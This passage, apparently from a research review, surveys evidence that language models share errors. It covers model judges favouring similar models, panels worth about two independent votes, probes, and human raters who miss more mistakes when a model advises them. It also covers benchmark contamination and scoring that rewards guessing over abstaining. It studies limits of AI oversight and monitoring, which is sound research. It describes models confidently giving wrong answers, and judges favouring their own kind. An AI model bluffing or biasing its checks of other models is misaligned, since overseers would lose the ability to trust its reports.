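For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always put all their probability on one option. If their answers were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 0.653. If they fail on the same questions, CAPA is 1 when they always choose the same wrong option. When they always choose different wrong options, observed agreement is 0.8 and CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Kappa calculated only from whether each answer is right or wrong would be 1 in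 both cases.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands made more similar mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend with a simpler measure. They took the questions that two models both got wrong and calculated how often the models chose the same wrong option. This share averaged 60% across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, it averaged 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture.

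Random choice is a weak baseline, because question writers often include one especially tempting wrong option. People might also converge on that option, but neither study tested people. Faulty reference answers could also explain part of the trend. They account for a larger share of apparent errors in strong models than in weak ones, and two good models will give the same "wrong" answer when that answer is actually right.

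Shared errors distort a model's judgement of other models. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models, weaker models scored too high because their errors often matched those in the key. Stronger models scored too low because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without a reference answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. All nine judges tended to favour models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

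### Why a larger panel adds little

If one model is an unreliable checker, a panel of several might do better. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey research converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

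effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

A panel with a correlation of 0.39 between judges can't be equivalent to more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges, however many judges it has. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. On this dataset the panel was 0.2 points more accurate than its best member, but on two similar datasets it was 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate.

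Kohli estimates that panels of people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. This comparison favours people, because the majority of the same pool of people defined the right answer. When a pair had more than one reasonable reading, the majority's reading always counted as right, and models that shared another reading were all marked wrong. Ambiguity doesn't explain everything, though, because the nine models still provided only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

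The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models in a panel fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, roughly twice the rate predicted by a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations. Voting could not have produced a correct answer to any of those 17. But software marked the answers by matching them to a reference, so a wrong reference answer would also count as a failure by all 67. With only 17 cases, a few wrong reference answers could account for much of the excess.

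Nobody has established why models from competing companies share so many errors. Likely reasons are that they learn from much of the same internet text and go through similar post-training. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with post-training being one of the causes.

### Reading internal activity instead of answers

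Two models that give the same wrong answer might still differ internally, and a checker that reads their internal activity could then tell them apart. In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana tested this in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* with 15 open-weight models from five families. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and counted how often both accepted a false one.

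They obtained two verdicts from each model. One was the probability it gave to answering "Yes" when asked if the claim was true. The other came from a probe trained on the model's internal activity with examples of true and false claims. A reader that says yes more often will accept more false claims, so the researchers adjusted the cut-offs to make both methods accept equally many. They then split the shared errors into the overlap expected from the error rates alone and the extra overlap due to correlation, as in the formula for the two checkers:

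| Share of false claims that both models accept | Answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from error rates alone | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Extra overlap due to correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Total | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the answers' errors (0.28 compared with 0.25).

A plausible explanation is that training a probe on labelled examples corrects errors a model makes in turning its internal activity into an answer, but can't correct errors where a false claim looks true in the internal activity of both models. Both may have learned the same misconception from similar text, or both may respond to how familiar a claim sounds. Gorbett and colleagues suggest these two causes but did not test them. They did check whether the probes made the same errors because they had learned from the same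 examples. Training each probe on a separate half of the examples lowered the correlation slightly for one type of probe, and not at all for the type in the table. The share of false claims that both probes accepted did not change for either type.

The models judged short claims without writing out any reasoning, so these percentages may not apply to a reasoning model that checks a long report or a program.

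### Three models forecasting the same events

Forecasts also test whether models err independently, because a forecaster can't look up the answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters and concludes that the three models act almost as "a single oracle with noise".

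The comparison with people is weak because the human range comes from earlier research, not from people who answered the same 568 questions. The measure also produces high correlations whenever forecasters are unsure. Two people who answered 50% to every question would both have an error of −0.5 when the outcome was yes and 0.5 when it was no. Their errors would have a correlation of 1 even if they had never met and had no bias. Part of the models' 0.77 correlation may therefore reflect only their uncertainty about the outcomes.

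All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

The models were also old by 2026, and some of the events had happened before their training ended. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions because the models had probably seen the outcomes, but leaving these out raised the correlation only to 0.78. To find out whether current models are less independent than people, researchers would need to have models and people forecast the same future events with the same information.

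### People who check with a model's help

A model's errors seem more similar to another model's than to people's. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters. The 3,957 items included checking facts, recognising deception by a model and judging whether an agent's plan was safe. Claude Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60, while people's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41.

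Groups of three raters, working without help and deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Someone who always knew which to believe when they disagreed would have been right on 78.0%. In theory, people could correct more than a third of the model's mistakes.

Shi and colleagues then looked at raters who had help from a model. In one version, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. These are the results, split by whether Sonnet's own answer to the item was right:

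| | Raters alone | Raters with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Sonnet got right | about 76% | about 84% |
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |

People are there to catch the model's mistakes, but their accuracy fell by almost half on the items the model got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed because a gain on the other items offset this loss. Offering alternative suggestions did little to prevent the loss. In one set of items about deception, when Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, raters who picked one of the suggestions chose the right one only 11% of the time.

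A different kind of help had a similar effect. Gemini broke each item into smaller questions and answered those where its confidence was high. Raters' overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On detailed plans that were unsafe, raters were right 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's help.

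Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters could explain part of the fall. Because they also chose tasks that were difficult for models, the figures don't measure how often people miss errors in everyday use. The raters were not specialists in the subjects they judged.

Other experiments make it more likely that the advice itself is responsible. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a randomised experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade when they believed an AI system had given it. In research by Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi, people answered questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%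 with a model's advice, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong on these questions, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to the effect of advice from a good model. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure have little reason to check.

People also rely on poor signs of quality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which users treated fluent writing or citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts work fairly well with a human colleague, who usually can't write a polished, well-referenced report without understanding the subject.

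### Expecting a model to fail where a person would

Nobody can check everything, so people concentrate on the parts they expect to be wrong. Those parts are fairly easy to predict when a person did the work, because someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do school arithmetic, and someone who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) points out, however, that models often define a concept correctly and then fail to apply it.

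Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such inferences. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then change their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimates for the other. When estimates did change, software could partly predict how.

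In one of their examples, a more capable model gives worse results. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who tries Model A soon learns to give it only arithmetic, and then gets no wrong answers. A user who sees Model B solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all mathematics. If that user asks equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of the answers will be wrong.

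Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in real models. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because people became overconfident after a short interaction. The participants did not hand work to the models, so this result depends on a statistical prediction of what people would believe.

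Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Nature* the same year. According to the Universitat Politècnica de València's press release on the study, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, models' performance did not match people's sense of how difficult a task was. Models still tended to do better on tasks that people found easy, but no task was so easy that people could safely skip checking the answer. In AlphaGalileo's copy of the release, Schellaert says that supervision by users "is not the solution", because people rely too much on models and fail to recognise wrong answers.

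The models in both studies are now old, and current ones make far fewer errors on easy tasks. But on the deliberately selected prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, the categories people found easiest still tended to be the hardest for models. Someone who checks only the difficult parts of a model's work can therefore miss errors.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people treat a model's failure at something easy as a warning, as they ought to. Each of the 577 American participants watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Some saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

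People who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen failures on complex ones bid 25 cents. The difference was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues had expected a larger one, partly because earlier studies had found that people think less of a system that fails at easy tasks. The difference may have been small because the pattern was easy to see in ten diagrams of increasing complexity. It would be much harder to notice in months of varied conversations with a chatbot.

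The number of failures had a clearer but still small effect. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure in ten, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, a chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Bids therefore fell by only 6 cents while the value fell by 20. This suggests that people adjust too little to what they see, although the bids may reflect participants' doubts about describing the diagram well in a prompt as well as their trust in the tool.

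### Choosing and testing checkers

The most common remedy for shared errors is to use models from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026) supports this. It used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The panel was more accurate than any of its members, although by Kohli's formula it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

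But a lower correlation doesn't guarantee many fewer shared errors. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models shared a family. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective votes from 2.2 to 1.9.

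Measuring a pair's shared errors is therefore better than inferring them from the developers' names. One can give both models work that contains known faults and count how many both miss. With 200 faults and two checkers that each miss 20%, both would miss about 8 of the same faults if their errors were unrelated, and about 24 if the correlation were 0.5. That difference is large enough to see in a single test. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model on questions with known answers. However, if people plant obvious faults, or a model from the same family writes them, the checkers may catch them all and still miss the same errors in real work.

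As a related test before combining models, Chen suggests counting how many questions in a set with known answers every model gets wrong. If they all fail on 5% of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be more than 95% accurate. A best model that already scores 94% could then be improved on by at most one percentage point. Even when there is room for improvement, it can be hard to achieve. On a mix of standard benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and always picking a right answer when any model gave one would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four ways of predicting which model to trust on each question, but they achieved almost none of that improvement. One of them, a language model given descriptions of the others' strengths, chose the best overall model every time.

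Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when nobody has the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that accept both share an error. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. The rest went unnoticed because both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The test therefore gives only a minimum, and a low result doesn't mean that shared errors are rare.

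Sending only disagreements to a person has the same weakness. In pairs of probes, disagreement exposed about two fifths of the more accurate probe's mistakes, and the person would never have seen the rest. Confidence is not a reliable way to choose cases for review either. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study, found that a model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. Shi and colleagues tried 260 software setups for choosing between the raters' answer and the model's. Even with the best-performing rule for each setup, the chosen answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than those from the better of the two sources alone.

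Human checkers also need to be tested on cases with known faults. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform alongside an AI system when it does well, moderately and badly. Its developers found that experts often struggle to notice and recover from the system's mistakes. An average over all cases can hide this, as it did for Shi and colleagues' raters, so results for the cases where the AI was wrong need to be reported separately.

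How and when people see a model's help may also matter. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which raters relied on a model more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence without its verdict. They also propose having people record their own answer before they see the model's, as Amoei and colleagues recommend for doctors. Neither method has been tested on the items where Sonnet's suggestions did the most harm. Both are likely to take longer than accepting a suggestion, and in this study raters who spent much more time on an item were not consistently more accurate.

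## Changing tests and training to remove known errors

Checking can limit the harm from a known error, but the error stays in the model. Developers can try to remove it by changing how they train the model or the tests they want it to pass. It is often hard to tell whether they have succeeded, because a model can learn the answer to a published question and keep the fault that the question exposed.

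### How a published question reaches a model

Within months of the first Mastodon post, the car wash question was online together with its answer. Jo states both in the summary of the first study, and Wu and colleagues print a correct answer beside the wrong ones from Gemini and DeepSeek. Developers who collect new web text for training will probably include pages like these. They may also write training examples to correct failures that users report.

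A test can influence a model even if nobody trains the model on the test's questions. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that developers in effect optimise test scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. If a company builds several versions of a model and releases the one that does best on a test, it has fitted the model to that test.

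Suppose a developer has added many car wash questions to the training data, and the next model answers "drive". These questions would help to show what the model has learned:

| Question | Right answer | What a right answer helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The published question | Drive | Very little |
| The same errand with a van, 80 metres away, in new words | Drive | The model memorised the published text |
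| Buying a gift card at the car wash | Walk | The model always says "drive" when it reads "car wash" |
| Getting a passport photo taken when your brother is passing the photo booth | Go yourself | The model learned only about cars |

Each row would need many questions, because a model can get one right by luck. Keeping the questions private stops a model from memorising them, but a private question about washing a van is still close to the published one. Anyone who runs private questions through a developer's own service also gives the developer those questions. The passport photo is the strongest test of the four if the developer has not trained on similar problems, which outsiders usually can't check.

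Even success on several related problems can be misleading. GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly on 16 of 18 prompts about the car wash and two similar errands, but Li and colleagues found that distance affected its scores the same way it affected those of the models that failed.

### Training on the form of a problem

The test GSM-Symbolic takes 100 published school mathematics problems and generates new versions with different names and numbers. *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 95.0% of the originals but averaged 87.7% over 50 sets of new versions. Scores varied by only about 2.3 points from set to set, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The model may have memorised some of the originals, although awkward numbers could also make the new versions harder.

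Gao and colleagues tried to close this gap by training models on the abstract form of a problem. If Li is 12 and Jung is 2 years older, for example, the model works with symbols and concludes that Jung's age is a + b. An equation solver then puts the numbers back. The model first learned from worked solutions in this form, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and formulas close to the reference. For comparison, the researchers also used reinforcement learning with ordinary solutions to the same training problems:

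| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 95.0% | 87.7% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary solutions | 96.0% | 88.1% | 81.5% |
| AbstRaL | 91.0% | 90.2% | 82.3% |

The last column comes from a different test, with altered versions of 1,319 problems. Ordinary training slightly widened the accuracy gap between the originals and the new versions. AbstRaL reduced it from 7.3 points to 0.8, but 4 points of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the originals and only 2.5 from higher accuracy on the new versions. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model was relying less on problems it had already seen. That may be right, but its accuracy on the full set of 1,319 original problems also fell, from 91.8% to 89.2%. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, improved on both the 100 originals (from 38% to 44%) and the new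 versions (from 34.0% to 44.6%).

The training also helped with some other kinds of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 43.7% to 54.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, while its scores on general knowledge hardly changed.

AbstRaL probably would not help with the car wash question, because the method starts from the conditions stated in a question, and this one does not state that the car must be brought along. A more direct experiment would be to train a model on minimal pairs covering four of the five kinds of hidden constraint that Li and colleagues describe, then test it on the fifth.

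### Why tests reward guessing

Some errors will remain after any training, so it matters whether a model flags uncertain answers. In the earlier paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests discourage models from doing so. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations. These errors reflect missing knowledge, not faulty reasoning, but the argument applies to any uncertain answer, including the result of a long calculation.

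Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining, even on a question about someone's birthday, where a random guess has about one chance in 365 of being right. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

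Kalai and colleagues propose that tests deduct points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Some human exams have done this, including earlier versions of the American SAT. If an answer has probability p of being right and a wrong answer costs L points, then

expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

Saying "I don't know" scores zero. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the test sets L = t/(1 − t). Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t then gives

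p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

The expected score from answering is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). Answering then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points for someone who is 80% sure and 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points for someone who is 70% sure, so only the first should answer.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 10 of them right. The guessing model has higher accuracy, 70% compared with 60%. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the guessing model scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the abstaining model still scores 60.

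### Whether models follow a stated penalty

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues gave such rules to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 when testing them on SimpleQA. The models abstained more as the required confidence rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

The researchers also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers conflict. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, however, the remedy raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55. It helped just as much when the penalty was applied but not stated, raising the score from 0.43 to 0.52, so the penalty alone is enough to make the remedy worthwhile. Stating the penalty has a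 separate benefit, because the model can adjust to it. Without the remedy, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the penalty.

Smaller models may abstain without following the required confidence level. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% when the required confidence was 75%. But with that instruction, raising the requirement from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the stricter requirement made them abstain slightly less. Moon then told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare two numbers, but they still barely responded to the requirement.

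Larger models can have a milder form of this problem. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. At the largest penalty, a model should answer only if it is about 99% sure. Moon says such penalties have only a partial effect. A test that states penalties therefore needs to report whether a model's decisions change with the penalty, as well as how often it abstains.

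There are also objections to the proposal itself. heise online's *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea* notes that AI companies use benchmarks to show off their models, so new scoring would upset rankings and threaten business models. It adds that there is more to an answer than whether it is right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories leave no room for a qualified answer such as "I would guess", and that users rarely state how confident a model should be.

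Only some tests have adopted scoring that penalises wrong guesses more than abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, ranks models this way. But Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to change, because developers pay less attention to separate tests of hallucination. *Humanity's First Exam* still counted refusals as failures, which is reasonable when every task has a solution but gives a model no reason to admit doubt.

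### Training models to express doubt

A model's wording is a poor guide to whether it is guessing. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge such as "probably". Answers with a hedge were wrong more often (64.0%), but 40.2% of those without one were also wrong.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence as a number. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues used

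reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while one with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating q = p, which earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Rewarding only the accuracy of q could backfire, since a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong and state zero confidence.

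The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Their main measure was calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
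| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's results on the trained task match what it would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. The new reward almost eliminated this overconfidence with little loss of accuracy. Some of the improvement carried over to the other tests, but the calibration error there, 0.21, is still large. One variant, in which Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics and added a short warm-up on examples of reasoning about uncertainty, introduced new errors. Accuracy on other subjects was 43.8% with the warm-up and 50.9% without it.

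Better calibration helps people decide which answers to check, but it barely changed accuracy on the trained task. It would also do little to help people catch an error like the one on the car wash problem if the model still gave its wrong answer high confidence.

Models can also be trained on problems that have no answer. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) showed that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics made models less likely to answer "I don't know". On unanswerable word problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites other studies that found the same tendency, though researchers disagree about whether the full training process makes models hallucinate more.

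The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that o3-mini had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary fact. The refusal rate on the human-written problems rose to 85%. The model also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, compared with 9% after ordinary training. However, its accuracy on ordinary school problems fell from 90% to 85%. Faulty training data may have contributed, because about 13% of the altered problems in a reviewed sample were not properly unanswerable. If some could still be solved, the training rewarded the model for refusing to answer them.

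The 99% is weak evidence that the model learned to recognise unanswerable questions, because all the answerable problems in the evaluation were mathematical. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored 100%. Shi, Zhao and Song would need to add factual questions with known answers to find out whether the model had just learned to refuse factual questions.

Training a model to follow a stated penalty also transferred poorly. Moon trained the open model OLMo 3 7B with two levels of required confidence. The model did not respond consistently to other levels, and it stopped abstaining when one line was added to the prompt. A version trained with four levels answered less often as the required confidence rose, but still failed the main test that Moon had set in advance.

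### Whether models should err like people

Developers could also try to make the remaining errors more like people's. Vafa and colleagues found that people can trust a model too much when it fails at tasks simpler than those it can do. If models failed mainly on tasks that people find hard, users would have a better idea of what to check.

Making models more like people would sometimes remove errors too. Centaur, the model trained on data from psychology experiments, lacked the strong bias towards answering "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1.

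But training a model to err like people could bring back mistakes it had learned to avoid. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some of the errors that models pick up from their training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Training a model this way could also make people and models worse at catching each other's mistakes. For example, a model that anchored on the same first impressions as a doctor would catch fewer of the doctor's errors.

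Users can benefit from predictable failures even if the model doesn't share human misconceptions. Developers can make it easier for users to know which tasks a model is likely to fail by removing its failures on tasks people find simple, without adding any on hard ones. Reliable confidence figures would also help. It is less clear whether people would catch more of a model's errors if the errors were human-like but equally numerous. People might look in the right places but find the wrong answers convincing. An experiment could settle this by giving people work from two equally accurate models, only one of which tends to fail where people do, and counting the errors they catch.
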